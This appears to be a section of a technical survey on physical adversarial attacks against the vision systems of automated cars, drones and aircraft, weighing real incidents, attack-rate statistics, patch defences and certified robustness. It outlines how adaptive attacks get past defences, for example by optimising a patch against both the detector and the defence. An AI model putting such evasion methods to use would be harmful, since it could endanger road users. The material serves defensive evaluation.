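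In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The activists knew nothing about the cars' software and spent almost nothing. Stopping was a cautious response to a real object on the bonnet, so the cones did not cause a perception error. The harm was blocked traffic and loss of mobility.

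Interference with satellite navigation is far more common. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that the rate of GPS signal loss on aircraft rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Six countries around the Baltic Sea told the United Nations' aviation agency that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. These figures include jamming as well as spoofing. Maritime analysts also blamed GPS interference for the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea in May 2025.

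These cases show that states and armed groups will disrupt the sensors of civilian machines, often as a side effect of trying to confuse an enemy's drones and missiles. They are not evidence about adversarial stickers, because GPS spoofing does not exploit a learned model. The incentives also differ, because one transmitter can affect every receiver within range, while a printed pattern affects only machines whose cameras capture it.

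The closest case in terms of motive comes from the war in Ukraine, where satellite images in 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. If that was the purpose, it was a physical hiding attack by a state against weapons that match camera images to stored ones. No public evidence shows that the tyres diverted a missile or that anyone computed their arrangement. The case supports the premise that someone will attempt an attack, but it gives less support to the premise about harm, because success would have protected the aircraft.

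Criminals have also fooled a perception model to make money. One ATLAS case study describes attackers who bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos of blinking faces, then fed these to a tax authority's face recognition service through a virtual camera on modified phones. Once registered as their victims, they sent invoices to supposed clients. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at more than $77 million. The attack was digital, because the attackers replaced the camera's picture without altering anything in front of the camera, and it didn't cause any machine to move.

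### Easier ways to cause the same harm

The sceptics' first objection was that the attacks did not work well enough. Lu and colleagues, who argued in a 2017 paper that there was no need to worry, printed altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, their most effective attack cut the detection rate to 45 per cent of the rate for unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, the rate was 96 per cent of that for unaltered signs, so the pattern had almost no effect. However, the detector found only 28 per cent of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left little for an attack to reduce.

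Five months later, three of the same researchers weakened their own case with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which describes patterns that fooled two standard detectors. Some of these patterns also worked as physical objects. They required large changes to the image, but they showed that the earlier failures were not due to a permanent obstacle.

Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection, that attackers have simpler options even if the attacks work. Their example is knocking over a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always prevents the car from detecting the sign, in any light and from any angle. A vandal could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. A subtle adversarial pattern takes expertise and may fail to transfer to the car's model.

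They conclude more generally that if an attacker can reach a goal more easily without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may miss something important about the system's security. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, they argue, an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the camera, to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

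The objection also concerns how much harm an attack would do. Wind knocks signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Gilmer and colleagues argue that designers must therefore build cars that can handle a missing stop sign safely. Such a car is also better protected against stickers on signs.

Evidence that real attackers choose simple methods comes mainly from online fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the software gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

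In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few test queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but attacks also take time and skill. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 3 gave a cost in money.

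*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, similarly states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it does not add a new search of the records.

Fraud is an imperfect guide to attacks on cars. Phishers can try thousands of pages and quickly learn which ones work, so they can succeed by guessing. Someone who attacks a car gets fewer attempts and may be standing at the roadside. This could make careful preparation more worthwhile or deter the attacker altogether.

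### Reasons to use a pattern anyway

The cost of materials is unlikely to deter many people. Wang, whose team tested four commercial cars, told UC Irvine (2025) that an attacker would need only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. But the team's patterns seldom worked on those cars. A serious attacker would therefore have to obtain the right car and test patterns on it, which costs far more than printing them, and knocking over a sign costs less than either.

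An adversarial pattern is harder to notice than a missing sign. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less conspicuous attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Suppose 100 automated cars pass a junction each day. If someone removes the stop sign and the city replaces it after one day, the removal affects 100 cars. If someone puts stickers on the sign instead and they stay up for 30 days, 3,000 cars pass them. Even if the stickers work on only one car in ten, they fool 300.

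The stickers also leave human drivers unaffected. This would suit someone who wanted to discredit a robotaxi company without endangering everyone at the junction, or who wanted a crash to look like a software fault. Removing the sign may be better for an attacker who only wants a collision, because it can mislead human drivers too.

Another argument is that a pattern which fools one car may fool every car running the same model, whereas an activist has to put a cone on each robotaxi. In an article held by the AI Incident Database, Steve Povolny, then a researcher at the security company McAfee, warned that a fleet of connected vehicles would be "one of the most impactful and enticing attack surfaces out there". Brown and colleagues pointed out that the design can also spread online.

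Shared software also helps the defender, because the company can correct every car with one update, while the attacker has to put up a print at each site. Mobileye told Ismail that its cars share map information, so its system would give less weight to a new sign that other vehicles had not obeyed. This could expose a fake sign after a few cars had passed, so an attacker who wanted to affect many cars would probably have to act in many places at once.

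The argument that attackers have easier methods is weakest when they want to hide themselves or their equipment from a machine. A vandal can remove a stop sign, but a person trying to escape a drone still has to be on the street, and an air force cannot hide every bomber indoors. They need something they can wear, carry or lay over the object, such as the umbrella that Xie and colleagues used against drones or the tyres on the Russian bombers. Their attack succeeds if the machine loses its target, even without a crash. On present evidence, physical attacks outside research are therefore more likely to begin with evading surveillance and weapons than with sabotaging family cars.

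Even then, the evader will use a computed pattern only if it works better than ordinary camouflage, and the tyres suggest that the evader may not need one.

### What miles without an attack can prove

Absence of attacks is evidence, and statistics can put a limit on how common they are. Suppose attacks occur at a constant average rate of λ per mile and independently of one another. The probability of seeing none in *N* miles is then *e*^(−λ*N*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

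*e*^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. If no harmful physical adversarial attack occurred in those miles, the upper bound on the rate of such attacks is 3 divided by 127 million, or about one every 42 million miles. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one attack by then. The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero, and further miles without an attack would lower the bound.

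How reassuring this is depends on how far the cars drive. At the maximum rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would face an average of two or three attacks each year. If automated cars drove all of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that American vehicles travel each year, the same rate would mean about 76,000 attacks a year.

The same rule applies to crash reports. If investigators had examined all 617 crashes for signs of an attack and found none, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that attacks cause fewer than about 0.5 per cent of such crashes (3 in 617). Without that examination, the count does not support this conclusion.

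Unrecognised attacks weaken the mileage bound in the same way. If people recognise and report only a fraction *r* of attacks, the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(*rN*). If they recognise and report one attack in a hundred, the bound rises from one attack every 42 million miles to one every 420,000 miles. If nobody recognises any attacks, the records give no bound on the rate.

*r* is probably low. In the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights*, a Tesla Model 3 mistook flags with "COOP" written vertically for traffic lights. If someone had hung the flags to cause that error, the car's display would have looked the same. According to the database, Waymo vehicles also passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, which led to an NHTSA investigation. When ordinary faults are this common, investigators have little reason to suspect an attack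 if a vehicle misses another stop signal.

The assumption of a constant rate is just as doubtful. Attackers choose when to act, depending on wars, publicity and the tools available. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that GPS spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by that August. A bound of 3/*N* calculated from the many quiet years beforehand would have been very low, and the actual rate would have exceeded it within months. Attackers also copy one another, so a successful design posted online could lead to many attacks at once.

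The figure also describes one company's cars, which carry LiDAR and radar as well as cameras and operate in a limited number of cities. It does not set an upper bound on the rate for drones or for cars that rely on cameras alone. It does not measure how well even Waymo's cars resist an attack, because a low rate of harmful attacks could mean either that attempts fail or that hardly anyone has made one. If hardly anyone has, the mileage gives no indication of what a determined attacker could do.

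## Experiments with defences that carry no proof

Engineers can defend a perception model without a proof by training it on attacked images, cutting adversarial patches out of each image, repainting the image with a second model, or looking for changes over time that would not happen in the physical world. According to premise 6 of the risk argument, these empirical defences are not enough for safety-critical machines because such defences keep breaking.

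### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to lower its loss on labelled images. Adversarial training attacks each image first, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked version. It looks for the θ that minimises

average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over δ in *S* of *J*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

where *y* is the correct label and *S* is the set of alterations the attacker may make. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack of the kind described earlier, except that it tries to make the model give any wrong answer. The trained model takes no longer to process an image than before. Training is slow, however, because each change to the parameters calls for a new attack.

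This is rarely practical for patches on object detectors. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49 hours on one graphics card to compute a single patch by the usual method. Their faster method produced 25 slightly weaker patches in 113 hours. They computed patches in advance and pasted them into half of a detector's training images, leaving the rest clean.

The patches hid 62.1 per cent of objects from the original detector and 16.2 per cent from the retrained one. When the team ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches hid 58.8 per cent. Retraining had protected the detector against the patches in its training set but left it almost as vulnerable as before to new ones. The 16.2 per cent figure may also overstate that protection. The retrained detector scored higher on images with familiar patches than on clean images, which suggests that the test may have reused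 training pictures.

Retraining did little harm to the detector's performance on clean images. It found slightly more of the real objects, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 74.4 to 70.9 per cent.

### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean up its input. Local gradient smoothing, from 2019, measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Computed patches are often full of abrupt changes, so the method smooths the areas where these are most concentrated before passing the image to the detector.

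Segment and Complete (2022) uses a neural network, trained on examples of patches, to mark each pixel it classifies as part of a patch. The defence then expands the marked area to a complete patch shape and blacks it out.

*PAD* (2024) describes a "patch-agnostic defense" that needs no examples of patches. The content of a patch usually has little to do with its surroundings, and its image quality often differs from that of the rest of the picture. The defense scores each area on both cues and combines the scores into a heat map. It selects the areas above a threshold, discards isolated points, and uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network, to help outline the patch before removing it.

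The image-quality cue works best on digital attacks. A printed patch passes through the same lens and sensor as everything around it, so the difference in quality may be smaller. In physical tests, *PAD* found the content cue more useful.

### Restoring the image

A generative model trained on ordinary pictures can replace suspicious areas with something more plausible. In one such method, DiffPIR, a diffusion model repeatedly predicts a clean version of the picture, and after each prediction the software moves the result closer to the camera's picture to preserve real details. DIFFender uses a diffusion model with two text prompts, one to locate the patch and one to repaint the area.

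NutNet uses a generative model only to find the patch. It splits the image into blocks and passes each through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild only clean images well. A badly rebuilt block therefore probably contains part of a patch, and NutNet paints it grey.

### Eleven defences in one benchmark

Published results for these defences were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks, patch positions and scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions, including nine empirical defences and two with proofs.

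The researchers used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches. Eight of the methods each produced a patch against each of 11 detectors, including several versions of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and the other five methods produced the remaining six patches. The researchers digitally pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures from two public collections, making 94,000 images. Most patches were meant to hide people from the detector, and a few were meant to make it detect objects that weren't there. The attacker knew the detector's internals but, in the main test, did not design the patches to get past any defence.

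The table shows how well the empirical defences work against hiding attacks. The main measure is the detector's average precision for people only, and a higher score means a better defence. The worst case is the lowest score across all combinations of patch and detector.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | No patch | With patch, average | With patch, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
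| NutNet | Blocks that an autoencoder rebuilds badly | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained to find patches, including natural-looking ones | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local gradient smoothing | Abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | An extra "patch" class in the detector | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
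| Segment and Complete | A network trained to mark patch pixels | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas of dense, unpredictable detail | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three are almost level on average, but NutNet does clearly better in the worst case. DIFFender's low rank is less certain, because its published code was incomplete and the team had to rebuild part of it. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 400 metres, so in this form it is too slow to use on a road. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) includes speed among its four criteria for scoring defences for autonomous machines.

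NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detector best, with the lowest attack success rate.

Some defences also failed against patches that did not resemble those in their training data. Against a rectangular pattern from the AdvCloak attack, the detector scored only 4.2 with Segment and Complete in place. After Zheng and colleagues retrained the defence on their own collection, which did not include that pattern, the score rose to 71.3. Retraining Adyolo on the same collection raised its score only from 18.3 to 22.4. Patches that looked like pictures of dogs were weak attacks. Undefended detectors still scored above 70 against them, but most defences hardly improved those scores.

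For a physical test, the team used a phone to capture 540 frames of printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from many angles. Defences that did well digitally generally did well in this test too. PAD was the exception and fell behind many of the others because it sometimes misclassified people as patches and removed them from the images.

### Segment and Complete, PAD and the adaptive attack

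The benchmark's ranking is based on attacks that don't take the defence into account. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed Segment and Complete but had little effect on PAD.

Segment and Complete relies on an ordinary trained network, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the network's output. The search can then minimise two things at once:

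loss from the detector + *w* × loss from the defence

The detector's loss is low when the detector misses the person, and the defence's loss is low when the defence fails to detect the patch. The weight *w* sets the balance between the two losses. Local gradient smoothing is similarly vulnerable because the attacker can add a term that rewards smooth patterns.

According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the team could not use this approach on PAD because they could not compute gradients through the Segment Anything Model. They instead attacked PAD indirectly, by requiring the patch to match its surroundings in content and appearance.

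PAD's resistance to attack therefore has two possible explanations, with different implications for safety. One is that its cues limit the attacker, who has less freedom to disrupt the detector when the patch must also fit its surroundings. Avoiding PAD may then weaken the attack. Zheng and colleagues give this explanation for Zmask and Jedi, two other defences that resisted adaptive attacks. If it also holds for PAD, the protection should last.

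The other explanation is that the attack on PAD was weaker than the one on Segment and Complete. An attacker could replace the Segment Anything Model with a simpler copy that has usable gradients, or search by trial and error as Burbano and colleagues did with their signs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented defences that had seemed strong because they denied the attacker useful gradients.

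The same doubt applies to DIFFender's resistance. DIFFender resisted attack better than NutNet because its diffusion model makes random choices, which complicate the search. But an attacker with more computing time can average over those choices, just as the sticker attacks average over views.

### Defences on a driving model

The benchmark measures how well detectors find people, but not how these defences affect judgements such as the distance to the car in front. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on the model that OpenPilot uses to estimate this distance. They digitally added attack patterns to the area around the car in front in recorded video. They also tested stop-sign detection with YOLOv8.

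The table shows the average error in the estimated distance. A negative error means the car seems closer than it is. Auto-PGD is a strong white-box attack. Random noise hardly affects the undefended model, so the errors in the random-noise column roughly show how much error each defence introduces by itself.

| Defence | Error within 20 m, Auto-PGD (m) | Error at 60–80 m, random noise (m) | Extra time per image |
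|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 0.1 | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | −1.9 | About 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 | −2.6 | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −24.2 | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | −43.0 | None |
| Restoration with DiffPIR | 5.0 | −5.3 | 1–2 s |

The three defences that worked best against the attack at close range also did the most harm at long range. With random resizing, a car 70 metres ahead would appear to be about 46 metres away, close enough to make some planners brake unnecessarily. Random resizing caused errors of more than 20 metres at that range regardless of the attack.

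The 43-metre error after adversarial training is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that training against close-range attacks distorted the model's distance estimates for faraway cars. However, the same model was wrong by less than 2 metres at that range under all three computed attacks, so the large error may come from a fault in one set of results.

Adversarial training could also lower a detector's score against attacks it wasn't trained on. A YOLOv8 detector trained on sticker-style attacks scored 40.8 against FGSM, a simple one-step attack, while the detector without adversarial training scored 72.7. But the sign results are weak evidence about strong attacks, because Auto-PGD, normally a strong attack, did less damage than random noise.

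A fourth approach, contrastive learning, trains a model to form similar internal representations of different versions of the same image. With this training, the stop-sign score stayed above 99 on clean images but improved only modestly under attack.

Chen and colleagues' attacker can change its digital pattern with every frame, which makes it stronger than a physical attacker using a printed pattern. But it is weaker in another respect, because the tests appear to reuse attack images made for the undefended model. They therefore do not measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

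### Checks over time and on the vehicle's behaviour

A temporal consistency check uses the machine's motion to predict where each object should appear in the next frame. Suppose a car travelling at 13.4 metres a second records 20 frames a second and detects a sign 30 metres ahead. In the next frame the sign should be 29.3 metres away and look about 2 per cent wider. If the sign vanishes, jumps or is given a different label while nothing blocks the view, the check raises an alarm.

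This check should expose a road sign projected for a fraction of a second, but it is a poor defence against a well-made printed attack. A fake sign on a board grows in the camera image as the car approaches, as a real one does. A pattern that hides a sign from the first frame to the last produces no contradiction, because the car never detected the sign. The check mainly forces the attacker to succeed in frame after frame, which the stop-sign simulations showed to be difficult.

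*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* proposes temporal checks but does not test any. The researchers instead tested whether different attacks leave recognisable "fingerprints" in a vehicle's behaviour. They drove a small robot car normally for 5 seconds and under attack for 8, with ten runs per attack. They measured how far its steering departed from normal, how long each frame took to process and how far the frame rate fell.

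The attacks did differ in their effects. Deliberate delays cut the frame rate by 75 per cent but hardly affected the steering. PGD, an attack that refines its pattern step by step, disturbed the steering and raised the processing time by 3,360 per cent.

Most of this would not help against a physical attack. PGD slowed the car because the researchers computed the attack on the car's own processor, whereas someone using a printed patch would compute it beforehand on another machine. The study's only physical attack projected false lane lines onto the floor. It changed the steering by 0.274 on the car's scale, nearly the same as the one-step FGSM attack (0.272), and added no processing time. Without the extra processing, the two fingerprints would be much alike, and a real bend in the lane could also resemble them.

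*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a broader approach. Engineers combine a mathematical model of the vehicle with machine learning to describe its normal behaviour, then look for departures from it. This can detect attacks nobody has seen before, but an accurate model of normal behaviour is difficult to build. The approach is better suited to forged sensor data, such as a GPS position that jumps while the wheels turn steadily, than to a hidden stop sign. A car that drives past a hidden sign behaves like any car on a road without one.

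The car also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. *AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller but leaves this to future work. If the backup stops the car, an attacker can block traffic just by setting off the alarm.

### Broken defences and the cost of an attack

The record supports the historical half of premise 6. Two years after the 2018 paper on hidden gradients, Chiang and colleagues argued that patch defences that clean up the input are vulnerable to white-box attacks. Lee and colleagues say this argument encouraged work on defences with proofs. The benchmark later showed the same weakness in newer methods, and Lee and colleagues' retrained detector lost nearly all its protection when they repeated the attack.

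An attacker can also avoid a defence by changing the type of attack. *PBCAT* (2025) notes that most defences deal only with patches, which it calls the simplest physical attack, and not with textures. If a texture covers a person's whole outfit, software that blacks it out may black out most of the person too.

None of this shows that a machine needs proof, because an unproven defence can still be useful if it makes attacks less likely to succeed or harder to carry out. A physical attacker already has to cope with distance, light and motion. In the benchmark's physical test, detection scores rose from about 60 to 85 as the distance increased to 9 metres, so the patches were losing their effect well inside the 15 metres that a car at 30 miles per hour needs to stop. *REAP* (2023), which applied patches to more than 14,000 photographed traffic signs with realistic angles and lighting, concluded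 that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. *AD²* makes a similar argument about attacks that use sound or electromagnetic waves. An attacker who also had to avoid its detector would need very precise signals, and background noise would interfere with them.

If a car remembers signs, an attack that hides a stop sign must work in every detection window, so a small drop in its success rate per window can greatly reduce its overall success. With three independent windows, a pattern that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time in each window succeeds on 73 per cent of approaches. If avoiding a defence lowers the rate per window to 70 per cent, the pattern succeeds on only 34 per cent. A fake sign needs to work in only one window, so the same reduction lowers its overall success only from 99.9 to 97 per cent. The argument that avoiding a defence weakens an attack is therefore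 much stronger for hiding attacks on cars with memory than for appearing attacks.

Its weakness is that the attack may need only more computing time, and only the designer has to spend that time if others print the same patch.

Defences also have drawbacks. Local gradient smoothing lowered the clean score by 6 points, and an operator would have to accept that loss on every journey to prevent attacks that may never come. Defences with proofs have this trade-off too. Against one of the benchmark's attacks, the two defences with proofs scored about 70, while PAD and NutNet stayed above 80.

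Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best separate the two views, but *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for driving detectors, provides part of the design. It defines a weak attacker, who optimises a patch against the undefended detector, and a strong attacker, who knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws while running. The strong attacker reflects Shannon's maxim that the enemy knows the system.

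The experiment would give both attackers the same car, computing time and number of test prints. Each would attack the car with and without the defence, first using digital images and then using printed patterns on a closed road while the tracker, planner and brakes were running. The researchers would count missed stops and needless braking, including on drives without an attack, and repeat the trial with more computing time and test prints. A cheaper version could follow Wang and colleagues' method of filming printed signs at the roadside and feeding the detection rates into a simulator.

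Premise 6 implies that the strong attacker's printed pattern will soon work about as well against the defended car as against the undefended one, whereas the argument from cost implies that it will remain much less effective against the defended car, even after the digital version has beaten the defence. Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive patches and printed patches, but they report no test of a printed adaptive patch.

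## Proofs against small changes spread over the image

A certificate answers the question that adaptive attacks leave open, but only for a stated set of changes. The most developed certificates limit the overall size of the change and let the attacker put it anywhere in the image. For a model *F*, an input *x* and a radius *r*, such a certificate guarantees that

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

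In words, no change of size *r* or less can alter the model's output for this input.

The size ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ depends on the choice of norm, which is a rule for measuring a change. An image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, scaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring signs. Adding 0.1 to each of four numbers gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 0.2 and an ℓ1 size of 0.4. Adding 0.4 to one number gives a size of 0.4 in all three norms.

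A "complete" method certifies every input whose classification no allowed change can alter, and finds a counterexample for the rest. According to *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2023), this is rarely practical because the problem is NP-complete and the running time of known complete methods can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most methods therefore compute a radius that is safe but too small, so they fail to certify some inputs that no attacker could exploit.

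### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that is easier to certify. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The software then runs the existing classifier on each copy and outputs the most common class.

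Let *pA* be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class A, and *pB* the probability for the runner-up B. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the certified ℓ2 radius as

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

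The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much, however erratic the classifier is. In the worst case, a change of size *s* reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *s*/σ) and raises B's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *s*/σ). *R* is the size at which the two shares are equal.

If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(*pA*) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) = −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. After a change of size 0.5, A would still have at least 61 per cent of the votes. B could tie with A only if the change were at least 0.64.

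Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a large network, so the software uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. If 9,000 copies receive class A, the lower bound is about 0.89, and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.61.

The error probability of one in a thousand is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound too high. If the bound is correct, no change within the radius can succeed, so the error probability is not the share of changes that succeed. A car that certified 20 frames a second could get up to 72 unlucky samples an hour on average, but each one matters only if some change within the overstated radius would succeed.

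That car would also have to classify 200,000 noisy copies a second. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, each copy of a 32-by-32-pixel image passes through a noise-removing network with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Cullen and colleagues point out that many processors can share this work because the copies are independent.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, or 1.6 in this example. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 1.9. A much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the object harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* eases this trade-off by using another network to choose the noise level for each image.

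The classifier must also be trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Without this training, earlier methods reached a certified accuracy of 10 to 13 per cent at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, little better than guessing. With it, the best of them reached 69.8 per cent at that radius and 29.2 per cent at a radius of 3, which allows a change just large enough to turn one black pixel white.

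The paper's own method scores 84.3 and 76.1 per cent at the same two radii and runs nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. However, it replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, so its result is a proof about the real network only if the approximation's error is also bounded. These scores are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Bounds carried through the layers

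Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values that each number in the image could take, then calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, without random sampling. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In many image networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero.

In a small example, an image has two pixels with values *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first pixel then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. One neuron computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Another computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which lies between 0 and 0.4. The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and outputs "stop sign" if the result is above 0.5.

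Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value of the second neuron from the lowest value of the first, giving a minimum score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But the network is safe, because the score is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is never less than 0.6. The first neuron reaches its minimum only when *x*₁ is 0.5, and the second reaches its maximum only when *x*₁ is 0.7. One pixel cannot have both values, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they varied independently.

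The ranges become less accurate in deeper networks, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. In the example, the score actually lies between 0.6 and 1.0, but the method gives 0.4 to 1.2. If the network took such a sum and difference in each of four layers, the last difference would actually lie between 1.2 and 2.0, but the method would give 0 to 2.8.

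One remedy is to train the network so that its ranges stay narrow, though this usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. Another is linear relaxation, which bounds each neuron with formulas in the original pixels instead of fixed numbers. In the example, *x*₁ would cancel out and the bound would be exact. Branch and bound considers separately the cases where a neuron's total is positive and where it is negative. It can settle problems that the other methods leave unresolved, but each extra neuron split this way can double the number of cases.

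### Limits on how fast the output can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant *K* if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than *K* times that amount. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this bound to certify an ℓ2 radius. If the sign of a score *f*(*x*) decides between two classes, the radius is |*f*(*x*)|/*K*. With a score of 0.8 and *K* = 1, no change with an ℓ2 size smaller than 0.8 can flip the decision. With more classes, the calculation uses the winning class's lead over its rivals.

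Once engineers know *K*, a certificate takes no more computation than running the model once, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, and involves no sampling error. Nearly every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to determine and often too large to be useful. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that may be far above the true value.

Hu and colleagues avoid this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The sum-and-difference layer in the example above is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. Two such layers stretch changes by exactly √2 × √2 = 2, so multiplying the constants gives the right answer, whereas interval arithmetic gave a range twice as wide as the true one.

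Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and report certified accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Their design leaves out attention, the central mechanism in transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. A company therefore could not simply apply the method to a transformer it already uses.

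### Certified accuracy and the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares programs that either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for six image classifiers trained with recent methods for certified robustness. α,β-CROWN, a program that combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 test images for each network. The permitted change is given as an ℓ∞ radius in grey levels, each 1/255 of the range from black to white. TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

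| Images | Permitted change (grey levels) | Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
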